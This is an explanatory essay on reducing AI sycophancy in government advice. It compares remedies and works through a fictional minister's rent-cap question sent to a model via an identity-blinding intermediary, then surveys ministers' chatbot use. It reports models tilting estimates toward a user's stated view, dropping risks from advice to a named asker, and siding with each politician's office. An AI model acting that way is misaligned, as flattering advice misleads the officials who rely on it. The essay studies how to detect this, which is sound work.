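Most of these experiments measured whether a remedy made models agree less with the user, not whether it made their answers more accurate.

| Remedy | Can the answering model still see the cue? | Effect on agreement or bias | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes | Unreliable, and sometimes reverses or increases the bias | Not measured by Christian and Mazor, Bhalla and Gligorić, or Dubois and colleagues |
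| Worked reasoning about the opposite opinion | Yes | Close to zero in most models, with some overcorrection | Not measured on the contested questions |
| Redaction or rewriting in view | Yes | Evens out groups or lowers sycophancy scores, but can distort answers | Not measured |
| Renaming the model | Yes | Large improvement in small models, little in strong ones | No consistent effect on correcting false assumptions |
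| Separate model rewrites the statement | No | Largest drop in sycophancy scores | Not measured |
| Blinded copy's verdict | Yes, because the unblinded model decides | Small bias remains in disputes | Not measured |
| Anonymous debate | Labels hidden | Close to zero in most cases | Fewer right answers lost, slightly fewer errors corrected |

Christian and Mazor could not measure accuracy, because nobody can say who is right in a dispute over an overhanging tree. They treat the blinded answer as the correct one, which is reasonable when the hidden fact should not affect the decision. It is less reasonable when the hidden fact is the user's opinion, which may be good evidence.

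Suppose a model is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions on its own, but always adopts the user's opinion when it sees one. Hiding users' opinions raises the model's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent if users are right half the time, but lowers it from 90 to 70 per cent if they are right 90 per cent of the time. A fair test of blinding therefore needs questions with known answers and users who are sometimes right. In Hong and colleagues' test of false assumptions, the user was always wrong, so ignoring the user could not make a model less accurate.

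## Routing a leader's question to an AI adviser through an intermediary

Researchers have tested rewritten questions, blinded copies and opposite hints separately, mostly on quarrels, personal advice and general debating points. A government that wanted frank answers from an AI model could combine these methods by placing an official or a program between the leader and the model. The case of a finance minister who has promised a rent cap shows what each step would involve. The minister, her message and all the figures are fictional.

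### The minister's message

The minister writes:

> I am Ana Keller, the finance minister. At the election I promised that my party, the Civic Union, would cap rent rises at 3 per cent a year. Please confirm that the cap will help tenants. The law lets us limit rises during a tenancy, but landlords can set any rent they like when a new tenant moves in. I have 200 million euros a year for housing, and I have to announce the measure in six weeks.

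The intermediary, an official in her private office, sends the model this version:

> A national government wants to help tenants with rising rents. It can limit rises during a tenancy, but landlords can set any rent they like when a new tenant moves in. It can spend 200 million euros a year and must announce a measure in six weeks. The options are (A) payments to low-income tenants, (B) a cap of 3 per cent a year on rises during a tenancy, (C) subsidies for building rental homes and (D) no new measure. For A, B and C, estimate the chance that low-income tenants will be better off after five years than under D. Explain the main risks, and list any missing facts that could change your estimates.

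| Detail | What the intermediary does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | Removes it | It has no effect on rents |
| Her party | Removes it | It hints at the answer she wants |
| Her office | Replaces it with "a national government" | Her powers matter, but her rank doesn't |
| Her promise | Removes it until the second stage | It reveals her view |
| Her request for confirmation | Replaces it with a request for estimates | It asks for one particular answer |
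| The 3 per cent cap | Keeps it as one of four options | It is the policy in question |
| Legal powers, budget and deadline | Keeps them | They limit what the government can do |
| Other options, low-income tenants, five years | Adds them | The model needs something definite to compare |

### Sorting the facts

The official first has to separate facts that affect the answer from facts that only identify the minister. One test is whether the best answer would change if someone else with the same powers, money and deadline had asked. Another finance minister would face the same housing market, so the official can remove the minister's name and party. A government that could also control rents between tenancies might need different advice, so the question should still state the government's legal powers. The support for this step comes from institutional practice, where forensic case managers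 make similar choices, rather than from an experiment.

The promise is harder to classify. If she made it in public, landlords may already be raising rents before the cap takes effect, which would affect whether the cap helps. The official could add that landlords expect a limit on rent rises, without saying who promised one. The damage to her reputation from breaking the promise matters only to what she should do, so the official can leave it until later.

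Even without her name, the size of the cap, the budget and the deadline may together identify her country, especially if the model can search the news. The official could round the budget and turn off the search, but the model would then lack recent housing data. To test the disguise, he could ask a separate copy of the model to guess who wrote the question. A copy told to guess will probably identify her more often than an adviser answering a question about rents.

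### Turning the promise into an option

The next step is to present the minister's policy as one possibility among several. A trial by Dubois and colleagues partly supports this, as turning users' statements into questions lowered sycophancy scores. They also found that models were more sycophantic when users expressed beliefs than when they made plain statements, and slightly more so again when users expressed convictions. A minister who has staked an election on a policy is likely to write with conviction.

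Turning her statement into a question would give only "Will a 3 per cent cap on rent rises help tenants?" The official's version also adds alternatives, which the trial didn't test. The support for adding them comes from an analogy with multiple advocacy, in which a neutral custodian makes sure a president hears the case for each option. The trial also didn't cover policy questions. Dubois and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether answers stay factually accurate after rewriting.

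The official should leave out who supports each option, because a supporter's name can change how a model rates an argument. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a report by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model gave the lower score because the foundation opposes nuclear power and seemed unlikely to have made the argument. Many people would find the argument more convincing from an opponent. Naming the minister's party could likewise make her rent cap look worse if the party usually sides with landlords.

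The order of the options may matter too. The official can rotate the list so that each of the four options comes first in a quarter of the runs, just as Christian and Mazor swapped the order of the two sides in each dispute.

### Running the named and blinded versions

The third step is to put the official's text to the model twice, once without the identity cues and once with only those details restored. The minister's original message would not be a fair named version because it also lacks the alternatives and the request for estimates, and those differences could explain any change in the answers.

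In a small test, AlgorithmWatch gave a model emails from the offices of two German politicians, Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The model favoured strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office and caution in its reply to Merz's, both with medium confidence.

The emails differed in more than the names, however. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it was worried about the burden on business, so we can't tell from the test whether the name, the party or the stated view reversed the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, which may have encouraged the model to take sides. AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes had no such effect in other cases.

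To separate the minister's identity from her promise, the official needs four versions. Suppose he runs each one 20 times, always in a fresh conversation, and gets these averages:

| Version | Estimated chance that the cap helps |
|---|---|
| Blinded | 61% |
| Name, office and party added | 63% |
| Promise added | 74% |
| Name, office, party and promise added | 78% |

If single runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 13-point effect of her promise is therefore very unlikely to be chance, though the two-point effect of her identity easily could be. With only one run of each version, the standard error would be about 11 points, and even the 17-point gap between the first and last rows would be weak evidence of a real difference.

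The evidence for this step comes from experiments that use the same method to measure sycophancy. They show that the method can detect a shift in a model's answers, but not that a leader who learns about the shift will make a better decision.

### Comparing the answers

The official should compare the reasoning as well as the numbers. If 18 of the 20 blinded answers mention that landlords may rent out fewer homes, but only 6 of the fully named answers do, the model is leaving a risk out of its advice to the minister, even if its estimates barely change.

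Whoever counts the warnings should not know which answers came from which version. A colleague could first remove phrases such as "as finance minister, you". This is analogous to blind review, and it protects the comparison from the bias of an official who hopes to find flattery or hopes to find none. Asking the model that was told who is asking to reconcile the two sets of answers would be riskier, because Christian and Mazor's models overruled a blinded copy more often when its verdict went against the user.

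A difference between the versions doesn't show which is more accurate, because the minister may have good reasons for her confidence. If she based her promise on an unpublished study, the official should add its findings to the blinded question, so that the model can use the evidence without any indication of who believes it.

### Recording the changes

The official should keep the minister's message, the version he sent to the model, the reason for each change, the model's name and every answer. There is a precedent in the Civil Jury Project's procedure for blinded experts, in which the intermediary states under oath how it chose the expert and that it consulted only one. A record of the number of runs would similarly show whether the official had asked the model more than once.

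Such a record is easier to keep for a model than for a human adviser. Christian and Mazor point out that anyone can read the prompt given to a blinded copy, since it is ordinary text, but nobody can review everything a human expert heard before forming an opinion.

Governments already ask for something similar, but vaguely. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance often calls for human oversight without specifying what the overseer should look for. The British government's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate what an AI system produces, which assumes they can identify what the system contributed. A reviewer who had both versions of the rent question could at least see what the official contributed.

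### Restoring the context

Once the blinded estimates are on file, the official can tell the model about the minister's position and her promise. He opens a new conversation, supplies the blinded answer and asks how she could introduce the cap, modify it or explain a change of plan. Her identity matters at this stage because a finance minister and an opposition leader would need different advice about the same promise.

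The official should also tell the model to keep the estimates unless a new fact justifies changing them, and to name that fact. He should then give the minister both answers, because if the second replaced the first, she would lose the only estimates her promise could not have affected.

The case for this step rests mainly on an analogy with how forensic laboratories release facts in stages. Christian and Mazor's experiment offers some support, since both models usually adopted the blinded verdict even though they could see which side the user was on. But the experiment tested one-word verdicts on disputes, and a long briefing gives a model many more ways to soften bad news without changing its estimate.

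The minister's further questions about rents need to go through the official too, because a single direct reply from her could reveal who she is. Christian and Mazor suggest an alternative, which they didn't test, where a program edits the conversation itself and the model continues from the redacted version. That would keep the model blinded for later questions but rule out advice on her promise in the same conversation.

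### How an AI adviser differs from a human one

An official can see how far a minister's promise shifted a model's answer by asking the question in separate runs, with and without the promise. This wouldn't work with a human expert, who would remember answering the first time. For the runs to be separate, the official has to turn off any feature that lets the model remember earlier conversations.

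Repeated runs are a poor substitute for several human experts, though. Two experts may have trained in different places and make different mistakes, while every run of a model shares the same training. If the model overestimates the benefit of rent caps by 10 points, the average will be about 10 points too high whether the official uses 20 runs or 2,000. The official would learn more about this kind of error by asking models from different developers, although their training may overlap.

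An expert witness who doesn't know who her client is can't slant her opinion to win more work from that client. A model has no career to protect, but its training may have rewarded answers that users liked, and hiding the minister's name can't undo that. Sycophancy also varies from one model to the next. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the later GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an official who measured a 17-point gap last year would need to measure it again after switching models.

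When the asker's identity is missing, a model may also make assumptions about who is asking and what they want. The official's text says that a government is asking, so the model won't take the minister for a student, but it may still presume that a government listing a rent cap hopes to introduce one. The official could test for this by also submitting the question as if from invented askers, such as a tenants' union and a landlords' association. If the estimate is 75 per cent for the union, 47 for the landlords and 61 for the blinded version, the blinded answer is midway between the other two, which is reassuring. If it were 74, the model might be assuming that an unknown asker sides with tenants. This check rests on analogy alone, and it can't show which estimate is correct.

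Human advisers tend to think harder when they expect to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. The official could also tell the model that a critical reader, whose views are not given, will check its reasoning. The original experiments were on people, so whether this would improve a model's answer is an open question.

### Missing context and slanted questions

Defenders of close contact between advisers and leaders would object that the model is missing too much. Miller cites Percy Cradock, who advised Margaret Thatcher and chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Cradock wanted intelligence and policy to occupy adjoining rooms with thin walls, "as in cheap hotels", so that analysts would know which questions were troubling ministers. He thought analysts' work would become self-regarding and of little use if they were too far away.

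One partial answer is that the official knows what the minister is thinking and can give the model what it needs. In the blinded question, the official asks the model to identify any missing facts, much as a blinded expert has to confirm that she has enough information before writing her report. If the model asks how many tenancies end each year, the official can supply the figure without revealing anything about the minister.

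This doesn't fully answer Cradock, because an adviser in the next room may also notice a question that nobody has asked. A model told that it was advising a finance minister might point out that lower rents would reduce the tax landlords pay. The official can ask the model to raise other issues, but it will have less information to help identify them. Withholding the minister's identity does little harm to a forecast of rents, but including it may be more useful if she wants to know what she has overlooked.

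The official can also slant the question. The minister asked whether the cap would help tenants, and the official turned this into a question about low-income tenants after five years. If the cap mainly helps existing tenants in its first year, his wording will make it look worse. He could instead favour the cap by choosing three weak alternatives to compare it with. Unlike the model, he has a career to protect, so the pressure to please the minister may move from the adviser to him.

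Unlike an official, a program has no career to protect, but a rewriting model still sees the minister's name and promise, so its wording may favour her view. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what the user meant, and that someone could misuse it to steer a model towards evasive answers. When Christian and Mazor let models write prompts for their own blinded copies, the models sometimes left out the question.

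The minister can catch some of these errors by approving the blinded text before it goes out and by saying which tenants she means. A critic of rent caps should read it too, because the minister is unlikely to notice a slant in her own favour. For an important decision, two officials could write blinded versions separately. If one version produces an average of 61 and the other 45, the wording matters slightly more than her promise did. These safeguards are based on analogies with editing and legal procedure.

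### Unwelcome answers

Blinding does not remove a leader's strong reasons to ignore an answer that undermines a promise they have already made. Miller writes that policymakers want to hear how to achieve an objective, not why it looks unachievable. They have invested their reputations in the policy and fear that changing course will look weak.

Running the question many times may make a welcome answer easier to find. In the rent case, the blinded estimates average 61 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points. If they follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of answers will reach 75 per cent. But the chance that at least one of 20 answers does so is about 56 per cent, and the minister could quote that one in her speech. The official should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and give her the average and the range.

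The same problem affects some otherwise good advice. AlgorithmWatch supports guidance, including the German government's, that tells officials to try several prompts for each question. This can reveal that an answer depends on the wording, but it also gives officials several answers to choose from, so the guidance is safer if they have to keep all of them.

Asking early helps more than any rule. The Civil Jury Project recommends that lawyers get a confidential blinded opinion before investing heavily in a case, while they can still drop it. A minister who asks before the election can abandon a poor policy without anyone knowing. Ana Keller asked after making her promise, so she will probably change only the details, if anything.

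### Requests that need an identity

Some questions need a check on who is asking. A finance minister may ask for confidential tax records, or for the weak points in the banking system, and a model that can't tell her from a stranger may refuse or give a vague answer. Governments handle this for human advisers by checking permission separately from the discussion. Miller describes State Department meetings where intelligence staff can share what they know if the others present have the right clearances.

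An intermediary could confirm the minister's identity itself and tell the model only that the asker has permission. Institutions do this with people, but its effect on a model's judgement would need testing. The permission is also a clue to the asker's identity, because few people have access to a whole country's tax records. Where the permission would reveal too much, the official could retrieve the records himself and include only the relevant totals in the question.

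An intermediary should also leave the context in some personal messages, such as one in which a leader describes a threat to her safety. Dubois and colleagues suggest exempting explicit requests for reassurance. That makes sense for someone in distress, but the finance minister also asked for reassurance, and exempting her would defeat the purpose of removing context.

### How leaders use chatbots now

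Several leaders have consulted chatbots themselves. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports on prompts that Peter Kyle wrote as Britain's technology secretary and that *New Scientist* obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle gave ChatGPT his full title when he asked which podcasts he should appear on. His title was relevant because he wanted podcasts that suited his responsibilities.

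Kyle also asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, and the published wording of that question doesn't mention his title. ChatGPT listed a lack of government support among the causes, which was a criticism of his own side. The records don't show whether it had information identifying him at that point.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said he often uses chatbots for a second opinion. In PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, he says he asks what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view may counter some sycophancy, but the question still reveals the user's original view to the model. His spokesperson said Kristersson never shares sensitive information. A critic replied that a skilled analyst could piece together the government's strategy from small clues. A model could also use those clues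 to identify who was asking.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day using AI chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his ideas, asks for two or three more, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements can be true only if structuring his thoughts doesn't count as official work, so official denials may understate how much leaders rely on chatbots.

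Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, report that they have not used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, though both use AI privately (Tech.eu, *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business*, 2026). The government said ministers direct the work and make the final decisions, while officials use a range of AI tools to support them.

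Staff already consult AI models on behalf of some leaders, but there is no sign that they hide whom they work for. LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs* describes how an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of the British prime minister's speech to the Welsh Labour conference. Such a draft reveals a lot about the speaker even without his name. AlgorithmWatch found official training material that encourages the opposite of blinding by advising officials to add context to their prompts, such as which minister a briefing is for.

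Governments are also building AI into their routine work. The OECD's *The Interministerial AI Assistant* (2026) describes a secure chat tool that helps public servants write, summarise and find information. In Britain, the government tool Redbox had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, before officials began closing it in favour of commercial products. It could present information as a note for the cabinet, a format from which the model can infer roughly who the reader is.

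The most ambitious system is in the United Arab Emirates, which launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that it consists of 32 AI assistants, which analyse policies and laws, make recommendations and work with ministers around the clock. In *Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, one specialist says such a system needs clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

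None of these accounts mentions a government or company that removes a leader's identity or opinion before an AI model receives the question. Most are short news reports, so an office could be doing this without publicity. The Emirati system, as described, would be hard to blind because its assistants also follow up on ministers' decisions. An assistant that has spent months helping to carry out a rent cap has information indicating what the government wants to hear about it, so the official would have to send a question about the cap to a separate model.
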